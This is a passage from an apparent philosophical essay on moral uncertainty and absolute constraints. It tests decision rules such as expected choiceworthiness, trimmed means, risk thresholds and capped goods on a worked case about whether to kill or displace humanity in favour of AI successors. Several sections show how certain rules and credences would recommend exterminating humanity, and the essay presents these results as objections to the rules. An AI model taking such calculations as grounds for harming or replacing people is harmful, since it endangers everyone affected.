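An absolute constraint should hold however efficient the successors become, and the most direct way to put one into the calculation is to make the penalty infinite. Suppose that Kill has a choiceworthiness of minus infinity if the rights theory is true. Any positive credence times minus infinity is still minus infinity, and no finite gain can raise it. For someone with a credence of 0.9998 in the impartial theory and 0.0001 in each of the other two,

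EC(Kill) = 0.9998 × 100 + 0.0001 × 0 + 0.0001 × (−∞) = −∞

Share has an ordinary positive score, so MEC ranks it higher. This is a veto, because one theory rules out an option however little credence that theory has and whatever the others imply. The veto also seems to remove the need for a common scale. Multiplying the impartial column by 100 million could reverse the finite calculation but changes nothing here, and nobody has to decide how many lives saved would justify a murder. The rights theory also forbids Displace, so the other two theories determine the choice between Share and Humans only. On the stipulated scores, Share ranks higher whenever credence in the impartial theory is above one in nine.

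So the argument would rule out replacing humanity even for a decision-maker who was almost certain that replacement was right. But the argument applies equally well to every other absolute prohibition.

### Doug's Lie

MacAskill and colleagues test the argument on Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. Doug is 99% sure of utilitarianism, on which saving the ten has a value of 10 and the lie has a value of −0.01. His remaining 1% credence is in an absolutist theory on which saving lives is good but lying is never permissible. If lying is infinitely wrong on that theory, the numbers are as follows, with the matching replacement case underneath.

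| Option | Additive theory (99%) | Absolutist theory (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doug lies | 9.99 | −∞ |
| Doug doesn't lie | 0 | 0 |
| Kill | 100 | −∞ |
| Share | 90 | 0 |

Under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC), Doug should let ten people die rather than lie to save them. MacAskill and colleagues find it obvious that he should lie, since he is nearly certain that lying is right and that a great deal depends on it.

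Few people will object when the same arithmetic rules out exterminating humanity. That may be because they have far more than 1% credence that exterminating humanity is wrong, and if so, their approval doesn't support the argument. In a fairer test that combines the two cases, an official is about to carry out Kill, and you could stop it with a lie. You presumably give some credence to Kant's absolute ban on lying. A constraint governs your own acts, so on Kant's view your lie is infinitely wrong, while the official's killings are not your violation. The reasoning that vetoes Kill would therefore also veto the lie that prevents it.

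Minus infinity also erases differences in severity and probability. It makes killing one person as bad as killing eight billion, Kill as bad as Displace, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing someone as bad as a certainty. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, recalls Alan Hájek's similar point about Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to seek faith. Every course of action has some chance of ending in faith, so by Pascal's reasoning they all have infinite expected value. In the same way, Share involves building powerful machines that might kill somebody, and a world of only humans would still have roads and police, which might too. If any risk of a violation is enough for minus infinity, the prohibition vetoes all four options.

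### Ross's two responses

The philosopher Jacob Ross first raised this problem, in 2006, and suggested two responses. One is "to endorse the Pascalian conclusion, however counterintuitive it may seem at first", which means Doug should not lie. The other is to fault Doug's beliefs, on the grounds that a rational person should give a theory so extreme that it swamps all the others a credence of zero, or at most an infinitesimal one, smaller than any positive real number.

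MacAskill and colleagues reject both a zero and an infinitesimal credence in absolutism. A credence of zero means being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind, but they can easily imagine evidence that would. For example, all our intellectual peers might come to accept absolutism after long reflection, or God might announce that it is true. Standard probability theory has no infinitesimals, and even if it did, a credence that low would be overconfident when philosophers such as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe have, on some readings, been absolutists. An infinitesimal credence might also fail to remove the veto, because an infinitesimal multiplied by an infinite quantity can be infinitesimal, finite or infinite, depending on the sizes of the two.

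Ross's advice about credence is harder to follow for killing humanity than for lying, because if any prohibition is absolute, the one against killing humanity is a good candidate. Absolute prohibitions also exist outside philosophy. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) points out that international law forbids torture whatever the consequences.

Ross has since developed a different view with Horton in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, on which an option is permissible if it maximizes expected utility relative to some permissible set of preferences. On a view like this, much depends on whether an infinite aversion to killing is required or only allowed. If it is only allowed, a morally uncertain person may treat the prohibition as a veto but doesn't have to.

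### Opposite absolute duties

Ross's other response is to accept the conclusion. This is counterintuitive, and MacAskill and colleagues raise the more serious objection that it leaves MEC with nothing to recommend. Anyone actually in Doug's position should give some credence to a view on which it is absolutely wrong *not* to save the ten, so refusing to lie also has an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity.

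The counterpart here is an absolute duty to create the successors. Suppose the decision-maker gives this duty a tiny credence, and that fulfilling it would be infinitely right. Kill fulfills the duty but breaks the ban on killing, so its total includes both plus infinity and minus infinity and is undefined. An undefined total isn't lower than any other, so MEC can no longer rank Share above Kill. Share also fulfills the duty, and does so without violating anyone's rights. But there could be a stronger duty to create the successors and leave them the whole world, which Share would break. If breaking that duty is infinitely wrong, all four options have a total of minus infinity and MEC can't rank them. Very few people believe in such a duty, but the veto argument applies at any credence above zero. Baker calls this result infinitarian paralysis, a term from Nick Bostrom.

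Part of the trouble is that ∞ multiplied by any positive probability is still ∞. Baker discusses a proposal by Eddy Chen and Daniel Rubio to use surreal numbers instead, which include an infinite number ω that behaves more like an ordinary quantity. Half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω is 0. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) develops another fine-grained system, in which a probability *p* of an infinite payoff is worth *p* times as much as the payoff. Its drawback is that one must either allow infinitesimal probabilities or restrict the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, roughly the principle that very slight changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference. With numbers like these, the opposed duties can be compared. If the decision-maker has credence *r* in the ban and *d* in the duty to leave successors the world, and each violation has disvalue ω, then the expected disvalue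 is *r*ω for Kill and *d*ω for Share.

A lexical model gives the same result without infinite numbers. It gives each option two numbers and compares the second numbers only when the first are equal, as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the first number is −1 if an act violates a constraint and 0 if it does not, while the second measures everything else. The expected value of the first number is then minus the probability of a violation. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves a related theorem about choices with a single unacceptable outcome. Under its axioms, an agent must rank options by the probability of avoiding that outcome and use expected utility only to break ties.

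| Option | Ban on killing and dispossessing (credence *r*) | Duty to leave successors the world (credence *d*) | Expected first number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | violated | fulfilled | −*r* |
| Displace | violated | fulfilled | −*r* |
| Share | fulfilled | violated | −*d* |
| Humans only | fulfilled | violated | −*d* |

The veto therefore holds only if *r* is greater than *d*. Someone with a credence of 0.001 in the ban and 0.0001 in the duty must not kill or displace, even if almost all their remaining credence is in the impartial theory. If *d* rises to 0.002, the same rule requires replacement, and the remaining 99.7% of their credence can only break the tie between Kill and Displace.

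For most people *r* is surely much larger than *d*, because many have long defended an absolute ban on killing the innocent and almost no one defends an absolute duty to make way for machines. But committed successionists, whom the veto would most need to restrain, are the most likely to have a *d* larger than *r*.

Even this comparison assumes that violating the ban is as bad as violating the duty, so the problem of intertheoretic comparison recurs at a higher level. If the first number counts victims, Kill scores minus eight billion times *r*, and the veto holds unless the duty is eight billion times as credible as the ban. A believer in the duty could respond by counting every successor who never gets to live. With the 10 trillion lives from the common-ground calculation, the duty would then prevail whenever *d* exceeded *r*/1,250.

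Under the lexical rule, nothing else counts until the probability of a violation is as low as possible. Baker objects to the related advice to take "the best shot at infinity", meaning the option for which the probability of an infinite good most exceeds that of an infinite evil. Suppose two prospects each offer a minute chance of an infinite good, an even smaller chance of an infinite evil, and otherwise an enormous amount of suffering. A third guarantees an astronomical but finite amount of whatever is best in life. Following the advice means choosing one of the first two. A strict "do not kill" rule has milder but more frequent effects of this kind. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that it might forbid a robot to drive at all, since any journey could kill someone. *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes rounding the expected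 violations so that very small risks count as zero, which again raises the question of how small a risk must be to ignore.

Two other treatments of absolutism would weaken the veto. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories lexically by how much a stakeholder believes them. Only the favorite theory then has a veto, so a committed impartialist's machine would carry out Kill. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) favors stochastic dominance for infinite payoffs and the simplest absolutist theories. An option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. Applied to the scores of the worked case alone, this rule permits both Share and Kill, because Share is sure to avoid the worst level but only Kill can reach 100.

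### Agreeing about the wrong instead of the good

So far the absolutist and the utilitarian have agreed on the value of saving a life, and the absolutist has given infinitely more weight to the wrong of lying. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the two could instead agree on how wrong it is to lie. The absolutist can still treat lying as infinitely more important than saving lives, by using lives saved only to break ties between options that involve equally many lies. But the utilitarian thinks that ten lives matter far more than one lie, and so now values the rescue on the same level as the wrong of lying. Under MEC, Doug should then lie.

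They find the original alignment more natural, but aren't certain of it, and suggest that Doug divide his credence in utilitarianism between the two versions. In their table, lying scores 99 on the higher level if the realigned version is true and −1 if absolutism is true. So Doug should lie as long as he has at least one-99th as much credence in realigned utilitarianism as in absolutism. (That table has the lie costing a tenth of a life. At the hundredth of a life given in the original story, one-999th would do.)

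The same move reverses the veto on Kill. Suppose killing a person is equally bad on the impartial and rights theories, and creating a life is as good on the impartial theory as killing a person is bad. The higher level then contains eight billion killings on the rights theory and, on this realigned impartial theory, the 10 trillion lives by which Kill beats Share. If we leave the special-obligation theory aside, Kill wins once credence in the realigned theory exceeds 1/1,250 of credence in the rights theory. Under MEC, someone with 90% credence in an absolute ban on killing and 10% in the impartial theory should therefore exterminate humanity, even if only a hundredth of that 10% is in the realigned version.

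It is hard to believe that anyone should act on that. One could reject the realigned version as a distortion of impartialism, since it makes creating a single happy life infinitely more important than the absolutist takes a rescue to be. But from the impartialist's point of view, the infinite penalty inflates the wrong of killing in the same way, and its infinite size doesn't come from the rights theory either. In a footnote, MacAskill and colleagues credit Tarsney with noticing a further difficulty, that two-level choiceworthiness may not fit their own account of comparisons, on which all theories measure options by the same kind of quantity. They also mention a simpler solution, which is to treat absolutism as an ordinal theory so that it cannot swamp other theories.

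### Astronomical stakes

The impartial theory can control a decision at a tiny credence even if it isn't realigned and contains no absolute duty. The encyclopedia defines *fanaticism*, roughly, as the thesis that for any sure good and any probability, however small, some finite good is large enough that a chance of it with that probability is better than the sure good, with a corresponding claim for bad outcomes. Total welfare has no upper limit, so anyone who maximizes its expected value is a fanatic in this sense. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of creating trillions of blissful lives. If there are enough of those lives, the gamble has the higher expected value.

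Someone might give the impartial theory a credence of one in a million and the rights theory nearly all the rest. With the earlier threshold of 1,000 lives saved per killing, they would still have to choose Kill if it produced over about eight quintillion (8 × 10¹⁸) more lives than Share. Estimates of how many minds a civilization could support by settling other star systems are well above that number.

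An infinite penalty blocks this, but total welfare may be infinite too. Baker observes that on the usual additive view, a world with infinitely many happy beings is infinitely good. Suppose successors would achieve such a world with probability *k* after Kill and *s* after Share. If that future has a value of ω and violating the ban has a value of −ω, Kill is better than Share when *p* × (*k* − *s*) is greater than *r*. With a credence of 0.9 in the impartial theory and 0.05 in the rights theory, killing would have to raise the chance of an infinite future by more than 5.6 percentage points. It is doubtful that killing would raise it that much, since Share already gives successors most of the world's resources. But for someone with a credence of one in a million in the rights theory, an increase of little more than one in a million would be enough.

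There are serious arguments for fanaticism, so it can't simply be dismissed as a mistake about tiny probabilities. The encyclopedia gives a simple one. Suppose you can either benefit one person for certain, chosen at random from a billion, or take a one-in-a-billion chance of giving all billion people a slightly larger benefit. Each person is equally likely to gain either way and would gain slightly more from the second option, so it looks better for everyone. Yet choosing it means giving up a certain good for a minute chance of a huge one. An argument against fanaticism is that fanatics must sometimes value a gamble above every one of its possible results, and they will accept a loss to avoid learning how it turned out.

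The argument about the billion people doesn't extend to Kill, because it concerns a fixed group whose members can all gain or lose. To reach the stronger fanaticism defined above, the encyclopedia adds a premise, such as the claim that adding enough good lives to the world can match any improvement. Opponents of replacement deny something very close to that claim.

MacAskill and colleagues reply mainly that ordinary decision theory has the same problem. Nobody should be certain that there is no infinitely good heaven, and whatever solves the problem for heaven will probably solve it for absolutism too. Baker doubts that the solution will carry over. In Pascal's Mugging, a stranger promises astronomical rewards in return for your wallet. Some philosophers answer that you may ignore anything you know to be false when making a decision, even if you give it some credence, and you know that the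 mugger can't provide those rewards. Baker agrees about the mugger but denies that anyone knows enough to rule out absolutism in this way, or the view that choices now matter enormously because of their effects on the far future.

Nor can anyone know the falsity of what Baker calls fanatical amplifications, versions of a theory that differ from it only in having far more at stake. The usual tests, such as intuitions about cases, simplicity and explanatory power, can't tell such versions apart. Every amplified rights theory has an amplified impartial rival. (Capping how much choiceworthiness can count, or ignoring very small probabilities, would restrain both, with problems of its own.)

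Baker also describes what accepting fanaticism consistently would require. The most urgent research would be finding out which infinite-stakes theory is the most credible, and this would lead beyond philosophy into "comparative religion and mysticism". People would then have to live by that theory. Someone who accepts fanaticism in order to protect humanity has no assurance that the most credible theory would protect it.

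### Rules that ignore extreme scores

Szabo and colleagues drop MEC instead. In their example, a firefighting robot in a burning building has time to deal with only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, but there is only a 50% chance they are home. Under a utilitarian theory, the robot should choose the left room, where it would save two people on average. Under a deontological theory that requires saving anyone in immediate danger, it should choose the right.

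| Option | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right, as the 1% theory recommends, because that theory's numbers are larger, though still finite.

Szabo and colleagues call a group of theories *dominant* if it settles the ranking of options when the remaining theories would have produced a different one. Dominance isn't always a problem, since a low-credence theory can be dominant just by breaking a tie. A decision rule is fanatical at a given credence if, whatever theories are already present, it is possible to add theories with no more than that total credence that dominate them. They prove that MEC is fanatical at every credence above zero, a property they call "Pascalian". The theorem shows that theories with large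 enough stakes would dominate, but not that the rights theory, or any other theory people believe, has stakes that large. Maximin, which picks the option whose lowest score on any theory is highest, is also Pascalian.

They propose two alternatives from statistics, where a mean is sensitive to outliers. For each option, the *trimmed mean* discards the theories that score it lowest and those that score it highest, each up to a total credence of *k*, and averages the remaining scores. Theories can then dominate only if their total credence exceeds *k*. The *median* is the middle score, with at most half of the credence on theories that score the option lower and at most half on theories that score it higher. Szabo and colleagues prove that the median is not fanatical at any credence below one half. Under both rules, the robot goes to the left room if *k* is 0.1.

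In the worked case, let the rights theory score Kill and Displace at minus one million and the other two options at 0. The rules then give the following results.

| Credence in the impartial theory | MEC | Trimmed mean (*k* = 0.1) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Share | Share | Share |
| 0.6 | Share | Share | Kill |
| 0.9 | Share | Kill | Kill |

With the trimmed mean, the prohibition keeps its veto only if its credence is above 0.1. Otherwise, the trimmed mean discards the prohibition, including its objection to killing everyone. At a credence of 0.9 in the impartial theory, trimming leaves Kill with 100 and Share with 90. Setting *k* at 0.01 would restore the veto. Szabo and colleagues take no position on what counts as low credence, so someone still has to decide how unlikely a prohibition must be before it stops protecting people.

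The median performs worse here. Once the impartial theory has more than half the credence, it settles everything, however slight its preference and however much the other theories object. At 51% the median chooses Kill, when MEC with no penalty at all for violating rights would give Share 65.5 and Kill only 51. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring every other theory in this way may be a steep price, and favor a compromise with a moderate amount of trimming. Their rules also need the theories to share a scale, as MEC does. Avoiding a veto by small theories does not tell anyone how to compare welfare with rights. (Some bargaining rules give a small theory a veto without any extreme scores.)

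A sequel, *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026), adjusts the credences instead of the scores. The robot is now in a hospital under military blockade and can save either a patient or a stock of insulin that many diabetics may need. Whether the insulin matters more depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot has neither the time nor the computing power to predict well. Szabo and Modgil would therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by a factor such as 0.1 where the theory relies on that forecast.

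Forecasts of what successors would do with the world over millions of years are far less reliable than that. If we apply the same factor to the impartial theory for all four options and rescale the credences to sum to one, a credence of 0.9 falls to about 0.47. Share then beats Kill by about 64 to 47, even with no penalty for killing.

But when the factor differs between options, the credence-weighted average can favor an option that every theory ranks lower. Suppose one theory scores option A at 2 and option B at 1, and another scores them at 10 and 9. If the first theory gets 90% of the credence for A and 10% for B, the averages are 2.8 for A and 8.2 for B. Szabo and Modgil prove that MEC and a wider class of rules can fail in this way once credences depend on context. They compare the failure to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses when the groups are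 combined, and don't regard it as a fatal flaw. A more basic worry is that an unreliable forecast is a reason to doubt what will happen, but not obviously a reason to doubt that welfare is what matters. The impartial theory can already allow for the unreliability by giving the predicted outcomes lower probabilities. Their factors also can't reach zero, so a theory with infinite stakes would keep its veto.

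## How much risk of violating a right is acceptable?

An infinite penalty makes the slightest risk of a violation count as much as a certain one. Deontologists, who believe in constraints, can avoid this with a *threshold view*, on which a constraint rules out an act if the probability that the act would violate it is above some level *t*. Below that level, good enough consequences can justify the act. If *t* is 10%, you may not do something with a 15% chance of killing an innocent person, however much good it would do, but you may sometimes do something with a 5% chance.

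Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, explains why an absolutist would want a threshold for acceptable risk. Forbidding every risk of violating a right would rule out almost every action, as the infinite penalty does. If the prohibition covered only actions that were certain to violate a right, it would hardly ever apply, because hardly anything is certain.

The idea also applies to doubts about morality. If the rights theory is true, Kill certainly violates a constraint, so a decision-maker's credence in that theory can serve as the probability of a violation. With *t* at 10%, the threshold would rule out Kill at a credence of 15% but not at 5%. Like the infinite penalty, a threshold doesn't require a common scale.

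But it is hard to see what would determine the value of *t*. Tarsney objects in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that it seems implausible for there to be nothing wrong with breaking a promise when you are 27% confident that you made it, but a strict prohibition at 28%. The jump looks even stranger for Kill. A government whose credence in the rights theory fell from 10.1% to 9.9% would go from an absolute ban on exterminating humanity to weighing the costs and benefits.

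A related proposal is to ignore very small chances. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) notes that this would let absolutist theories give usable advice about risk. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar objects that the advice would then depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Suppose a firefighter planning a controlled burn may ignore anything with a probability below 1%. The firefighter must consider a 3% chance of dangerous weather, but may ignore all of it if it is divided into a west wind, an east wind, a rise in temperature and so on, each with a probability below 1%.

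### Two Skiers

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) raises a puzzle for threshold views that remains even if we know the right threshold. Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people unless you shoot that skier. Your moral theory tells you to kill deliberate attackers in defense of others, but absolutely forbids killing anyone who threatens others innocently. You can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

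Suppose *t* is 10%, and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. You should shoot the first skier, since 9% is below the threshold, and you should shoot the second for the same reason. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (0.91 × 0.91) = 0.172,

or about 17%, so you should not shoot both. The theory tells you to do each of two things and forbids you to do the pair.

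One could reply that the first shot uses up the permitted risk, which makes the second one wrong. Huemer tests this reply on criminal trials, assuming an absolute ban on punishing the innocent. A rule that courts may convict only when the chance of innocence is below 0.01%, a thousandth of the threshold, seems more than careful enough. But if each conviction carried a 0.01% risk, the chance that at least one convicted person was innocent would pass 10% after 1,054 convictions, and the courts would have to close. Counting only each person's own decisions doesn't help much, because a juror who had once voted to convict someone with a 4% chance of innocence would need stronger evidence in the next trial than a juror serving for the first time.

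Tarsney instead judges each choice separately, so whether a combination of choices is permissible depends on whether each choice in it is. On this view, you may shoot both skiers, even with a single bullet, provided you also had the option of shooting either one alone. But if you can only shoot both with one bullet or not shoot at all, you face a single choice with a 17% risk, and you must let twenty people die.

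Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, but thinks absolutists have to draw an odd line somewhere to block a series of small steps. Suppose one person may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten. Then a thousand people may each take that risk with different targets, one person may take it a thousand times, and one person may take all thousand risks at once by pressing a single button. Next, suppose the risks are linked, so that exactly ten of the thousand targets will turn out to be innocent. Finally, suppose you know their names. You are now killing ten identified innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutism was supposed to rule out. Tarsney prefers to draw the line at the step from many choices to one. On that view, a government might run a thousand separate programs to make room for successors, each with a tolerable risk of killing someone, even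 though it could not adopt one indivisible program with the same effects.

### A threshold for each person

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend thresholds by applying them to each person at risk separately. If a constraint exists because each individual can object to what you do to them, then whether it forbids an act depends on how likely the act is to wrong that individual. Each skier has a 9% chance of being killed while innocent, so on this view neither has a decisive complaint, and you may shoot both. Courts can also stay open because, although they are nearly certain to punish some innocent people each year, the risk to any given person is small.

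This fits the idea that murder is wrong because it violates the victim's claim, which a penalty on bad outcomes doesn't account for. The puzzle remains when two acts threaten the same person, but such cases are rarer. Huemer's reply is more damaging. In his example, the threshold for acceptable risk is 10% per person, and a soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more people than it would kill.

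| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all civilians or all combatants | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million civilians | 10% | 1,000,000 |

Only the first tactic exceeds the limit, so a soldier who had to choose between the brother and the cities would have to destroy a city. The same rule would permit a lottery that killed a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, if the successors who replaced them were happy enough. A second limit, on the chance that *anyone* suffers a violation, would rule out the lottery but would again require closing the courts.

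### Deriving a threshold

Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from stochastic dominance, the rule against choosing an option if another is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket is worse if the coin lands heads, but it stochastically dominates the heads ticket because both have an even chance of paying at least $1 and only the tails ticket can pay $2.

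Suppose you have tickets to a game this afternoon but dimly remember promising your friend Petunia to help paint her house, and you can't reach her to ask. Apart from any promise, the game is worth 20 to you and painting is worth 5. You are sure that promises bind absolutely, so keeping one ranks above any enjoyment and breaking one ranks below everything else. Tarsney writes these levels as +∞ and −∞, but only their ranking matters. The chance that you promised is exactly one half.

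| | Promised (0.5) | Didn't promise (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | +∞ | 5 |
| Game | −∞ | 20 |

To check for dominance, find the chance that each option reaches at least a given level.

| Chance of at least | −∞ | 5 | 20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Game | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting is here at least as likely as the game to reach any given value, and more likely to reach some, so it dominates. The game could do better only on the chance of reaching 20, which for the game equals the probability that you didn't promise. Painting reaches at least 20 if you did promise, because keeping a promise ranks above 20. So painting dominates exactly when a promise is at least as likely as not. If the probability of a promise is 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of reaching 20 and painting has a 0.49 chance, so the rule permits either.

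The threshold falls if the tempting option might disappoint. Suppose your team has a one-in-three chance of losing, in which case the game is worth −10. At a 0.4 chance of a promise, the figures become:

| Chance of at least | −∞ | −10 | 5 | 20 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Game | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If the chance that you promised is *q*, the game reaches 20 with probability (1 − *q*) × 2/3, and painting reaches it with probability *q*. These probabilities are equal when *q* is 0.4, so that is the new threshold.

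Tarsney also gives a version in which the doubt is moral. You know you told Petunia yes, but you were in the hospital on strong painkillers when you did, and you aren't sure whether a promise made in that state binds you. The tables stay the same, so the method for handling doubts about facts can also handle doubts about the rights theory.

### Kill against Share

Applying the method to replacement requires two assumptions about levels. The first is that violating the ban on killing ranks below every score on the other two theories, and respecting it ranks above all of them. The second is that equal scores on the impartial and special-obligation theories represent the same level. The method requires weaker assumptions than maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) does, because it uses only the order of the levels, not the distances between them.

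If the impartial and rights theories are the only contenders, Share dominates Kill when the rights theory has a credence of at least 0.5, as in Petunia's case. Including the special-obligation theory lowers the required credence, because Kill scores 0 on that theory. Share then dominates Kill whenever the rights theory is at least as credible as the impartial theory. If all three theories are equally credible, a credence of one third is enough. At the standard split of 0.4 for the impartial theory and 0.3 for each of the others, Share narrowly fails to dominate Kill.

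| Chance of at least | −∞ | 0 | 10 | 80 | 90 | 100 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Share | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Humans only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Kill is still irrational at this split, because Humans only dominates it. But this depends on the coincidence that Humans only scores 100 under the special-obligation theory and Kill scores 100 under the impartial theory. If the impartial theory gave Kill 101, Kill would have a 0.4 chance of scoring at least 101 and Humans only would have a 0.3 chance, so Humans only would no longer dominate. The rule doesn't require distances between scores, but it can be very sensitive to small disagreements about their order.

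The assumption about respecting the ban matters even more. It seems reasonable to rank keeping a promise to Petunia highly because it fulfills a duty, but not exterminating people is much less of an accomplishment. If the rights theory gave Share a score of 0 for merely avoiding wrongdoing, someone with 99% credence in that theory and 1% in the impartial theory could still rationally choose Kill, since no other option would offer even a 1% chance of reaching 100.

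Tarsney offers a partial remedy in a footnote. Suppose you are also very uncertain about how choiceworthy your options are for reasons unrelated to the choice, and this background uncertainty is the same for every option. Kill is then no longer the only option that could reach high levels of choiceworthiness, because Share could reach them by chance. If violating the constraint is very bad, the threshold can fall arbitrarily close to zero, whether or not respecting the constraint is very good. It falls further when the possible violation is more serious. How far it falls also depends on how uncertain you are, which is hard to measure, and Tarsney leaves open whether deontologists should accept this kind of background uncertainty.

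Tarsney concedes that the 0.5 threshold in the simple cases looks too lax for the most serious constraints. A judge should not stop worrying about punishing the innocent because the chance of innocence is 49% instead of 51%. Tarsney answers that dominance sets only a minimum, and that deontologists can add stricter rules. He also says that if consequentialist reasoning takes over below the threshold, the results can be no worse than those of one's favorite consequentialist theory. This is not very reassuring here, because the consequentialist theory in question ranks Kill first.

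### Capping the good

A stricter rule would make the acceptable risk depend on how serious the violation is. Tarsney worries that this turns deontology into weighing expected values, and so gives up much of what made it distinctive. Lazar sees no conflict, arguing that deontologists can discount a reason in proportion to its probability and count anything special about constraints as part of the reason's strength. He thinks, for instance, that killing an innocent person in war is objectively worse if the soldier knew that the victim was probably innocent, because taking the larger risk shows more disrespect.

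Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, works out which kinds of absolutism can handle risk. A satisfactory theory should meet these conditions:

- It gives a verdict on every act.
- It forbids some acts that are not certain to break a constraint.
- It permits some acts that might break one.
- Its verdict doesn't change when someone describes the same acts one by one or as a whole.
- When only two acts are available and they do equal good, it permits only the less wrongful one.

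A theory cannot meet them all if its verdict on a risky act depends only on that act's own features and not on the alternatives. Such a theory needs a fixed limit on risk. Permissible risks can then add up to a forbidden one, as they do with the skiers, unless the theory treats the separate acts and the whole as morally different. It also gives no guidance when every option exceeds the limit. If a government had to choose between a 20% and a 90% chance of exterminating humanity, a 10% limit would forbid both, though the 20% chance is clearly less bad.

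Comparing options by expected moral value avoids these problems, but Lee-Stronach shows that it can also eliminate the constraint. If each unit of good adds the same value whatever else the act involves, then enough good will outweigh any finite wrong.

His last result is that two rules satisfy all the conditions and keep the constraint. One is the lexical rule, under which any difference in expected wrongdoing determines the choice. The other keeps ordinary expected value but limits how much the good can count against a wrong. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, use this kind of model to argue that orthodox expected utility theory can rescue absolutism.

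Suppose the value of saving lives approaches but never reaches 100, while killing an innocent person has a disvalue of 1,000. A certain killing is then always wrong, however many people it would save. A 10% chance of killing has an expected disvalue of 100, so a large enough rescue can justify any risk below 10%. Smaller rescues justify less risk. If saving *n* lives is worth 100 × *n*/(*n* + 10), saving ten is worth 50 and justifies a risk of up to 5%, while saving ninety is worth 90 and justifies up to 9%. The 10% threshold is the ratio of the cap to the disvalue of killing, so a less serious wrong would have a higher threshold. Someone still has to choose the cap, however, so that choice is now where the arbitrariness lies.

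It may seem odd that helping one more person counts for less because you have already helped others. Lee-Stronach answers that the moral value of doing good can depend on how you do it. If you torture a child to make a society happy, the happiness does little or nothing to justify the torture. He finds the same idea in Kant, for whom a good will is a condition of the worth of everything else. It is natural to say the same about Kill, but an impartialist can reply that the successors' lives would go just as well for them whatever their makers had done.

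Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn, in *Absolutism and its Limits*, reject infinite weights as untenable but also argue against bounding. To see one problem, suppose each of the skiers has a 4% chance of being innocent. The first shot has an expected disvalue of 40 and saves ten people, which is worth 50. The second shot also has an expected disvalue of 40, but saving ten more people adds only about 17. So whether you may save the second group depends on whether you have already saved the first, much as the standard of proof for Huemer's jurors depended on their past trials.

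A worse problem arises in large populations. If the badness of killings adds up while the good is capped at 100, no benefit can justify a policy expected to cause more than 0.1 wrongful deaths. That would rule out the courts, and probably any large public project. Capping the total badness of killings as well would avoid this, but then the difference between killing a thousand people and killing eight billion might count for very little.

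The cap does address the worry that engineers could make successors efficient enough to outweigh any finite penalty. If the gain from Kill can never exceed 100 and the total penalty for exterminating humanity is 1,000, a credence above about 9% in the rights theory always rules out Kill. But this works only if the cap applies to the impartial theory's gains, and that theory has no cap. Imposing one changes the theory. The model therefore helps a convinced absolutist who is unsure of the facts much more than it helps someone who is unsure whether absolutism is true.

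### Independent risks and shared doubt

Most of the cases so far involve independent risks. Suppose a policy gives each of eight billion people an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongful death. About 80,000 people would be expected to die, and at least one almost certainly would. The policy is acceptable if the threshold applies to each person's risk, but not if it applies to the total risk.

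Doubt about whether killing is wrong at all works differently. Kill violates the rights of everyone it kills if the rights theory is true, and nobody's rights if there is no constraint against killing. With a credence of 0.05 in the rights theory, each person has a 5% chance of having their rights violated, and the chance that anyone's rights are violated is also 5%. Adding victims doesn't raise that chance, so the puzzle about the skiers doesn't arise, and it makes no difference to Kill whether the threshold applies to each person's risk or to the total risk.

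Factual risks can be shared too. A machine with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone exposes each person to the same risk as the policy does, and the expected number of deaths is the same, but the machine will almost certainly kill nobody.

| Case | Risk of a violation for each person | Chance of any violation | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with independent risks | 0.001% | almost 100% | 80,000 |
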